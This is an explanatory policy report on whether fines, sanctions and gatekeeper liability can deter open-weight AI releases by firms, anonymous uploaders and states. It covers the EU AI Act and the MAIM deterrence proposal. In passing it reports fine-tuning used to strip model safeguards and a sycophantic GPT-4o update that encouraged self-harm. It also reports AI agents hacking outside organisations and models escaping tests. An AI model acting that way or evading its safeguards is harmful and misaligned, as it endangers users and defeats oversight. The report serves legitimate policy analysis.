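# Can threatened penalties constrain open-weight AI releases and state actors?

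## Open-weight models, penalties and the actors they must reach

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish such models. The best of them are now months behind the strongest closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. A government that wants to limit what gets published, or to make publishers take precautions first, usually passes a law that forbids an act and threatens a penalty for committing it. How well that works depends a good deal on who is considering publishing, because a large domestic company, a foreign firm, a pseudonymous individual and a foreign government have different things to lose.

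### What weights are and what follows from publishing them

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, to compute an output from an input such as a question. Developers train the model by running it on a huge number of examples and gradually adjusting the weights until the outputs serve the intended purpose. Training is the expensive part, but the resulting weights are just a set of files, and anyone who has those files has the trained model without paying to train it.

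Some developers who let everyone download these files call their models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open source traditionally means publishing the code and data too, so that others can reproduce the work from scratch. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But people can use or alter a model with the weights alone, without rebuilding it.

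*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, describes what changes once a model's weights are released. Users can customise the model in ways its developer never planned, and the developer can no longer see what they do with it or cut them off. Because users run the model on their own or rented machines, their data never reaches the developer. This helps a hospital keep its data confidential, but it also makes misuse harder to spot.

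The developer also cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Hugging Face, the site where developers typically publish, can delete a page, but people who already hold the files can put them on mirror sites or share them directly. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not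 have removed the copies people already held.

Licence terms do little to make up for this. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can use it to undo that training. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that a user with enough data and effort can strip the safeguards from any model, so the practical aim is to make removal laborious, and laboratory tests are needed to determine how laborious it is. Filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs are even easier to defeat, because the user can run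 the model without them.

Large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA notes that this makes legal measures such as takedown requests more effective against them than against small models. This advantage does not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

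### Benefits and risks

Much of the benefit of open release comes from the same loss of control that worries regulators. The British government's AI Security Institute acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can keep private data at home, adapt a model to a narrow task, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or retire it. Outside researchers, including safety researchers, can study the internals of a near-frontier model, and firms that could never afford to train one can build on it, which reduces the dominance of a few large developers. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Open-weight models are also used to cause harm. Casper and colleagues report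 that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, public but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each. In deciding how much of such harm to attribute to openness, NTIA argued for counting only the marginal risk, meaning what open weights add to the risk from closed models and other existing technology. In 2024 it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, but models have become far more capable since then.

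### The gap in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which put the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai (the maker of GLM-5.3), also publish models near the top. The leading American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December for software engineering and office work. Amazon said customers had asked for open weights so that they could run a model on their own hardware and train it on their own data.

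*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the latest general measurement of how far open models trail the closed frontier. It uses a composite index of test scores built for comparisons over time, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open model. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights were released, and it grew only because a month passed. Earlier open flagships trailed by similar margins at release: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 in early 2025, and Kimi K3 by 95. Open models have therefore kept pace for two years without catching up. Epoch AI, using a different index, estimated an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. Both methods compare only public releases, and the closed laboratories may have reached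 the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

An estimate of three or four months may understate how far open models lag, because the gap depends on the test. Developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, towards questions that anyone can look up. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on those with secret questions. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it rested on private questions or answers, and the open models' deficit grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new index, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The new tests also differ in content, so leaked questions may not explain the whole jump. But Amazon found a similar pattern. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark,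 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3, but on software tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3.

Regulators care most about dangerous abilities, of which computer intrusion is the best studied. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, its US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, equal in cyber skills to a closed model from February. In October Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

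The newest result, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), comes from simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. On three new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June 2026, though neither got through the hardest. Kimi's open weights came about five months after the closed release, so open models trail closed ones by roughly as long as before, but the hacking abilities they catch up to are now greater. In spring 2026, closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and by November anyone could download a model with roughly that level of ability.

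### Penalties and two kinds of deterrence

A penalty is any loss or restriction that an authority threatens to impose for a forbidden act, such as a fine, damages, prison, loss of market access or a place on a blacklist. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty after it, as when a driver leaves a loading bay free because wardens patrol the street and issue tickets. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, as when the council puts a row of bollards across the bay. The bollards work even on drivers who have never heard of the fine, can easily afford it or have false number plates.

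A court can fine a publisher of model weights, but it cannot recover the copies. A threatened penalty therefore has to deter the publisher before release. If it doesn't, it has failed for that model, though the punishment may still deter later releases. Denial here includes withholding the specialised chips needed for training and building safeguards into the weights that fine-tuning cannot easily remove. Some measures both punish and deny. For example, a government that bars a company from buying advanced chips because of something it published punishes the company and makes its next model harder to train.

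The word "sanctions" has two meanings that are easily confused. Lawyers use it for any legal penalty, including a fine on a domestic company. In foreign policy it means economic sanctions, which are restrictions on trade, finance or assets that one government imposes on another state or on foreign firms and persons. Economic sanctions are one kind of penalty, and how states respond to them is weak evidence of how a company responds to a fine.

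### Four kinds of actor

A company with assets in the regulating country is the easiest to threaten. Amazon, for example, has bank accounts, buildings, customers and executives within reach of American courts, and its lawyers will read the statute before the release date. US authorities can collect whatever fines the applicable statutes set.

A foreign company without such assets can lose only what it has, or wants, in the regulating country. Which companies are outsiders depends on who is regulating, so Moonshot is an outsider to Washington but a domestic company to Beijing, and Amazon is the reverse. Being an outsider is also a matter of degree, since few large developers have no foreign customers or suppliers. Moonshot distributes Kimi through Hugging Face, an American company. A government that cannot reach the developer may be able to reach a gatekeeper like this, meaning a third party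 whose cooperation the penalized act requires, such as a hosting site, cloud provider or payment processor.

An anonymous publisher may live and own property within a court's jurisdiction, but the court can't enforce a penalty against them without knowing who they are. Such a person needs no data centre or research staff, because fine-tuning someone else's open model costs a tiny fraction of what training it did, and posting stolen weights takes only the files and an internet connection.

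A state can be involved in an open-weight release in several ways. It can be the developer, as in Switzerland, where Mozilla recounts that a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published it. It can be a sponsor, lending money or computing power to a company that publishes under its own name. Or it can be the government with power over a developer, as Beijing is for Moonshot, able to forbid a release, encourage it, or shield the company from foreign penalties. A foreign court cannot forcibly collect a penalty from a finance ministry. Other governments can threaten economic sanctions or some other worsening of relations, but the targeted state can make threats in return.

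Any one of these actors can make a capability available to everyone. If a penalty stops one release, someone beyond its reach may publish a similar model, and Raschka's December figures give a rough idea of the effect of this substitution. If a threat had kept every American developer from publishing, the best open model in the world would have been no worse, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available. Ergo would probably have led if the Chinese developers had held back instead, and open models would have matched the closed models of June rather than those of the beginning of September, a difference of 84 days. This estimate leaves out what each side learns from the other's published weights, so the effect of losing either side's releases could be larger.

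## Theory: when a threatened penalty changes a decision

A developer considering an unlawful release stands to gain something by publishing and may lose something if the authorities respond. The standard economic theory of deterrence compares the gain with the possible loss. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses.

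### The expected penalty

Suppose a publisher gains *Y* from a release, a conviction costs *f*, and the probability of conviction is *p*. The publisher's expected utility is then *p*·*U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)·*U*(*Y*), where *U* is how much the publisher values a given sum. For a publisher who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*, and the threat deters the release if *pf* is larger than *Y*. A one-in-ten chance of a $100 million fine has the same effect on such a publisher as a certain fine of $10 million.

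By this arithmetic, the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few of them and punish those few severely, because investigators and courts cost money while raising a fine is free. Becker suggested that this kind of saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture.

Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of getting caught. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment, and inferred that offenders on balance like risk. *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin's later restatement of his 2013 review of the evidence, offers another explanation. People who are arrested can lose their reputation, friends and economic standing, and these losses depend much more on getting caught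 than on the length of the sentence. Longer sentences also bring diminishing returns. In California, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group who did not. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. But in a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the prospect of a short but imminent and nearly certain stay in jail led many people to pay. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the consequences, provided they are unpleasant enough to matter.

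Most of this evidence concerns individuals and ordinary crime. A large AI company with a legal department may follow Becker's calculation more closely than a car thief does. A company that publishes under its own name is also easy to identify, so its *p* depends mostly on whether a regulator will bring a case and win it.

Delay weakens a fine further. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $100 million fine payable in three years is equivalent to about $75 million today. Nagin notes that delaying a fine always helps the person who owes it, but delaying a prison term may not, since some people would rather get it over with. Delay matters a good deal for open-weight releases because the publisher gets most of the attention and new users straight away, while a contested case may take years.

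### Penalties beyond what a court can collect

The formula also assumes that offenders can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the case where they can't. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because that is the most anyone can take from them. The expected penalty is therefore *p* times the fine or the wealth a court can take, whichever is smaller, so raising the fine above that wealth does not increase the expected penalty.

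Shavell called such parties judgment-proof. The term covers people who cannot pay, but writers on liability have often also used it for people who are never caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate these "disappearing defendants" from injurers who lack the money. In their terms, an anonymous uploader is a disappearing defendant, while a foreign lab with few assets in the country is judgment-proof.

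The table below applies the formula to three publishers who face the same law. All the figures are invented.

| Invented figures | Domestic firm | Foreign lab | Anonymous uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $20 million | $20 million | $5,000 |
| Fine set by the law | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Most the court could collect | $100 million | $10 million | $30,000 |
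| Probability of having to pay | 80% | 80% | 2% |
| Expected penalty, paid after three years and discounted at 10% a year | $60 million | $6 million | $450 |
| Does the threat deter? | Yes | No | No |

If the legislature raises the fine to $1 billion, the two right-hand columns do not change. The increase might affect only the domestic firm, which had already decided against the release. To deter the uploader, the police would have to raise the probability of payment from 2% to about 22%. To deter the lab, the government would need control over more of its money, or a way to make the release less profitable.

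Shavell considered several remedies, but each works for only some publishers. Compulsory insurance makes an actor pay for expected harm in advance, through the premium. But if the insurer can't observe how careful its customer is, the customer has less reason to take care than they would without insurance. A minimum-assets rule excludes anyone who couldn't pay for an accident, including those who could pay for the expected harm. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars of damage, but whose expected damage is only $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A comparable rule for model releases would presumably exclude many universities and small labs. Neither rule does much about anonymous uploaders, because they won't apply for insurance or submit accounts.

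A prison term can be a severe penalty even for someone with little money. If the uploader in the table regards prison as being as bad as losing $1 million, even a 2% chance of it amounts to an expected loss of $20,000, four times the gain. That is enough to deter the uploader in theory, but Nagin's evidence suggests that a small chance of a severe punishment tends to deter less than this calculation implies.

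The legal standard can also make a threatened penalty more effective. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any harm they cause, so precautions only reduce the chance of having to pay, whereas under a negligence rule, injurers who take due care owe nothing. Shavell showed that this stronger incentive leads some injurers to take full care even though their assets are smaller than the harm they might do. By the same reasoning, a poorly funded lab has more reason to test a model before release if testing frees it from liability than if it must pay for any harm regardless.

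### Gatekeepers

Shavell also considered extending liability to third parties who have their own assets and some control over the injurer. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines one version of this, in which the law holds private parties liable if they could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate but did not. Accountants and lawyers are the usual examples, and hosting sites and cloud companies could play the same role for open-weight models.

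A gatekeeper changes the calculation by reducing what the release is worth. Suppose $15 million of the foreign lab's $20 million gain comes from customers who find the model on a hosting site in the regulating country or run it on a cloud there. If the hosting and cloud companies refuse to carry it, the gain falls to $5 million, below the expected penalty of $6 million, so the lab has reason to hold back. The uploader would be much harder to influence this way, since someone who wants the files to circulate and does not need to be paid can use a file-sharing network instead.

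*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says that computing providers, one kind of gatekeeper, can tell roughly what type of job a customer is running and how much computing it has used, largely from non-confidential data they already have. The International Center for Law & Economics opposes tighter restrictions and wants the United States to abandon failing export controls, but its *Open Models, Closed Minds* also argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse.

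The record of gatekeeper liability in finance is less encouraging. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists its known weaknesses: gatekeepers depend on their clients for income, they may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and when several work on one transaction, misconduct can fall outside what each of them checks. A free model on a hosting site probably brings the host little revenue, so the host is more likely to err by removing too much. A cloud company whose largest customer is an AI developer is more like an investment bank with a valued client. Tuch adds that policymakers find gatekeeper liability hard to justify because they must show that adding it deters misconduct more cheaply than direct liability would. That is easier to show when the direct offender is abroad or unknown.

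### Substitution

A threat that deters most publishers can still fail to keep a capability from becoming available, since one release is enough. Suppose five labs could each release a comparable model, and a threatened penalty deters each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To reduce that chance to 10%, the threat would have to deter each lab with a probability of about 0.98.

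The risk of a release grows over time. If new models of the same importance arrive every six months and the labs decide afresh each time, the chance that nobody releases anything over two years is about 12%. A single lab beyond the law's reach also raises the risk. If the threat stops each of four labs with probability 0.9 but the fifth with probability only 0.2, the chance of at least one release in a single round is 87%, up from 41% when it stops each of the five with probability 0.9. Tougher penalties for the other four could not bring the chance of a release below 80%.

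These figures depend heavily on the assumption that labs decide independently, but labs read the same court rulings and watch the same regulator. If they all hold back or all publish together, the chance of a release is only 10%. A well-publicised first prosecution might make their decisions more alike in this way. Competition can have the opposite effect, because a lab that publishes while its rivals hold back gets all the users who wanted an open model. If no two labs ever release together, the overall chance rises to 50%, even though each lab still publishes only 10% of the time. A regulator who knows only that each lab complies with probability 0.9 therefore cannot tell where between 10% and 50% the chance of a release lies.

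The labs may also differ in capability. If only two of the five can build a model good enough to be dangerous, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 19%. The other three labs' decisions don't matter yet, but they probably will as those labs catch up. Deterring the leaders then delays a dangerous release, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the best undeterred lab is.

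### Threats between states

Carrying out a threat against another state also hurts the state that made it, so the target may reasonably doubt that it will follow through. Thomas Schelling, whose writing on bargaining shaped nuclear strategy, put this problem of credibility at the centre of deterrence theory. The target must also believe that it will avoid the penalty if it complies. The threat of a blacklist gives a lab no reason to hold back a model if the lab expects to be blacklisted anyway.

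The expected-penalty formula can accommodate this by splitting *p* into the probability of attribution, meaning that the threatening state correctly identifies who was responsible, and the probability that it then follows through. In another invented example, economic sanctions would cost the target $50 billion. They would cost the sanctioning state $10 billion in lost trade, and retaliation could cost it another $15 billion. The sanctioning state will go ahead only if it values the result, including its reputation for keeping its word, at more than $25 billion. If the target thinks there is an 80% chance of correct attribution and a 30% chance of follow-through, the expected penalty is $12 billion, less than a quarter of the nominal $50 billion.

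Attribution is unusual for open-weight releases because developers generally put their names on them. The hard part is establishing how far a government was involved, and the case for punishing the state depends on that.

Around 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. He regarded denial as the more credible threat because carrying it out does less harm to the defender. A government may even expect to benefit from withholding chips from a rival, although it gives up sales and may face retaliation.

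### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI competition between states. They describe a regime they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this regime, if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because each state expects this, none makes the bid. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

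*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the only state with superintelligence might develop weapons good enough to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival. They would also have the means to stop it, because frontier development depends on data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, on fragile chip supply chains and on laboratories with weak security. Under MAIM, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy, is especially worth deterring.

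This regime bears only indirectly on open weights. It targets states that want a capability for themselves, whereas a publisher gives the capability away. Sabotage could stop a model during training, but after release there is no single data centre to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect deterrence to control terrorists and other rogue actors, and their proposal relies on denial for those actors instead.

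Critics have questioned nearly every step. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND Corporation commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which abandons its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. This resembles Shavell's problem, because the penalty cannot exceed what the state would give up by complying. Suppose the project costs *K* and is worth *V* if it succeeds, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. The state goes ahead if (1 − *s*)*V* exceeds *K*. If the cost is a tenth of the value, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter the state. If the saboteur can impose a further loss as large as *V*, for instance through war damage or sanctions, the required probability falls to 45%, but carrying out the threat becomes much more dangerous.

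Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if a state refuses to stop. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and threats tied to the most dangerous methods might steer it towards safer ones. They also doubt that any state would continue once it understood how its rivals would respond. The point about spending is plausible, but slowing a state's project is not the same as dissuading the state from pursuing it.

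Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that attribution and retaliation would be less reliable than in the nuclear case. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither because it rests on preemption, and a wrecked data centre is out of action whoever wrecked it. They are right about stopping the project, but they also want early, limited sabotage to signal that a state has crossed a line. That signal will be lost if the victim blames an equipment fault or the wrong country.

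Timing may be the most serious difficulty. David Abecassis warns in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an intelligence recursion might finish in days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if necessary. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states can't see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict but attribute this to the race itself, with or without MAIM. But a state acting under MAIM still has to decide when to attack, and bad information can lead it to attack too early or too late.

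MAIM also depends on AI projects staying easy to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and argues that this would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, but ordinary protection against thieves and spies also makes sabotage harder.

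### Formal models of the race

Several recent papers model the problem mathematically. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a state considers a first strike that succeeds with probability π, brings destruction *D* if it fails, and involves a loss *I* whether or not it succeeds. The state strikes only if victory is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 10 (invented numbers), that threshold is 120 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 1,000 if the chance is one in ten. A rival that will reliably retaliate makes π small, so attacking becomes unattractive. In the paper's account of the AI race, the winner dominates completely, the loser has no second strike, and waiting does not make a state any safer from global catastrophe. A larger catastrophe therefore does not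 raise the threshold for action, whereas with nuclear weapons it does. This result depends heavily on the assumption of total dominance, which Wildeford and Delaney dispute because they think China and the United States are probably only months apart.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a less bleak conclusion by varying the capability gap between a frontrunner and a laggard and the risk of catastrophe. If both states think the potential cost of catastrophe is high enough, each prefers to pause out of self-interest, without being threatened. At somewhat lower perceived costs, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but fear that the other will cheat. At still lower perceived costs, fear of the rival's first-mover advantage outweighs the expected cost of catastrophe, and both race. In another case, the frontrunner prefers to pause while the laggard still prefers to race. The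 temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states' capabilities are closely matched. Where the main obstacle is fear of cheating, a larger penalty helps only if someone can detect the cheating, so verification matters at least as much as the threat.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) connects that point to time, using a game that links the cost of deterrence and verification to the physical window in which a state can still respond to a rival's advance. In the game, a state is tempted to cheat by secretly making an advance that benefits it later, and monitoring limits that temptation. An inspection system fast enough for one period may therefore be too slow for the next, and deterrence may work for only a limited time.

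Some strategists at RAND would rather reduce the damage a rival could do than threaten its projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that a rival gains less from attacking or from getting ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience is a form of denial, and unlike MAIM it would also help against someone who misuses a downloaded model, because a patched computer network is harder to attack, whoever the attacker is.

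### If only outlaws have the weights

The theory so far concerns publishers, but a familiar objection to restricting open weights concerns the people who download them. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in MacCarthy (2026), *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, holds that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the files anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments still ban guns, he says, to the great benefit of public safety, and they ban copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material although some people will always break those laws. A ban on dangerous models would reach the big hosting sites and cloud companies, and would make the models as unattractive to ordinary firms as anything else on the dark web.

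Guns are a poor comparison in one respect, because a smuggler has to supply each weapon separately, while one copy of a model can supply everybody. Copyrighted works and abuse material are closer comparisons, since those files also cost nothing to copy. MacCarthy's point about hosts and clouds is weaker for small models that people can run at home. He concedes that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities and companies, and looks to cooperation with China where it can't. He would also make access to the American market conditional on compliance with US safety rules, which, in terms of the earlier table, would give foreign labs more to lose.

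Peng assumes that the weights are already public. If a threat prevents publication, bad actors have nothing to download. Whether it can prevent publication depends on the reach of the law and on substitution. Once the files are out, a ban can only affect who uses them, and partial compliance then has some value. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), which covers the rules developers attach to their licences, suggests that companies will probably comply because of the legal risk. It adds that most users have no interest in generating prohibited content. This supports the prediction that many people would obey, but it also means that many of them were never going to do any harm.

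How much a ban helps therefore depends on who causes the harm. Suppose 900 opportunists would each do one unit of harm with a certain model and 100 determined offenders would each do 20, for a total of 2,900 units. If a ban deters 80% of the opportunists but only 10% of the determined offenders, harm falls to 1,980 units, a reduction of about a third. That would be a real gain for common harms such as fraud or fake sexual images, where many users are probably opportunists. It would be much less reassuring for a harm such as a pandemic, which a single determined group might cause.

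Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may make matters worse, because he expects people to turn to informal tools, offshore providers and illicit supply chains that nobody is watching. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled chips. These examples show that people evade bans, but they don't show how much use there would have been without a ban, so they can't establish that the risk merely moved. In the invented example above, each remaining user would have to become about 46% more harmful to cancel out the benefit.

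Displacement also reduces visibility less when there was little to begin with. A developer already can't see what a company does with an open model on its own machines, so if a ban leads that company to switch to a closed model, someone can see more of what it does than before. The loss is greater when users leave a monitored cloud service for a private server, or when a model moves from a public hosting site, where researchers can examine it and the host can delete it, to a file-sharing network. Gomes expects that monitored cloud access, with subsidies for those who can't afford it, would keep more users in view, though people set on evading oversight would still go elsewhere. He prefers leaving weights open and building checks into the hardware that runs them.

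## Legal analysis: which penalties exist and whom they reach

The calculations above assumed a law that forbids a release, but as of December 2026 almost no such laws exist. The European Union and three American states require developers to write documents, assess risks and report incidents, and threaten to fine those that don't. An authority that wants to stop a model from spreading mostly has to use older laws, such as those on exports and data protection, written without downloadable AI models in mind.

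### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks. A provider is whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market, wherever they are based, so the Act covers Moonshot as well as Mistral. A provider's duties depend on whether the model is open source and whether it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

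| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
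| Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

A model counts as open source here if its weights, architecture and usage information are public and a free licence lets anyone use, change and pass it on. The training data can stay secret. Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude models that people must pay to use, and models whose licence bars commercial use or use by very large companies.

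The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below this threshold. The presumption misses some important open models. According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A standard rule of thumb multiplies these two figures together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Chinese flagship models of late 2026 may well exceed the threshold, but a developer that trains efficiently can stay below it with a very capable model.

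People who alter someone else's model mostly escape these duties. Under the same guidelines, they become providers only if the alteration uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the anonymous uploader in the previous section would probably have no duties under this part of the Act.

A foreign provider's authorised representative checks its documentation and responds to the regulator. But fines fall on the provider, so having a representative gives the EU someone to contact without giving it assets to seize. A foreign lab whose open-source model falls below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't have to appoint a representative.

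The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The Commission can also act against the model itself. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Such an order is the closest the Act comes to banning a release, though for an open-weight model it could affect little beyond the download page.

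So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent them to more than thirty companies. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The copyright questions went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks or had published no summary of their training content. The copyright and training-summary duties also apply to open-source models, so these questions are more likely than the safety ones to affect open-weight developers.

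In October the Commission disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. No fine appears to have followed yet. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

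The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm from defects. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim compensation from the importer or authorised representative. This resembles the gatekeeper liability that Shavell and Kraakman discussed. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which probably covers most hobbyists and many academic releases.

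### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

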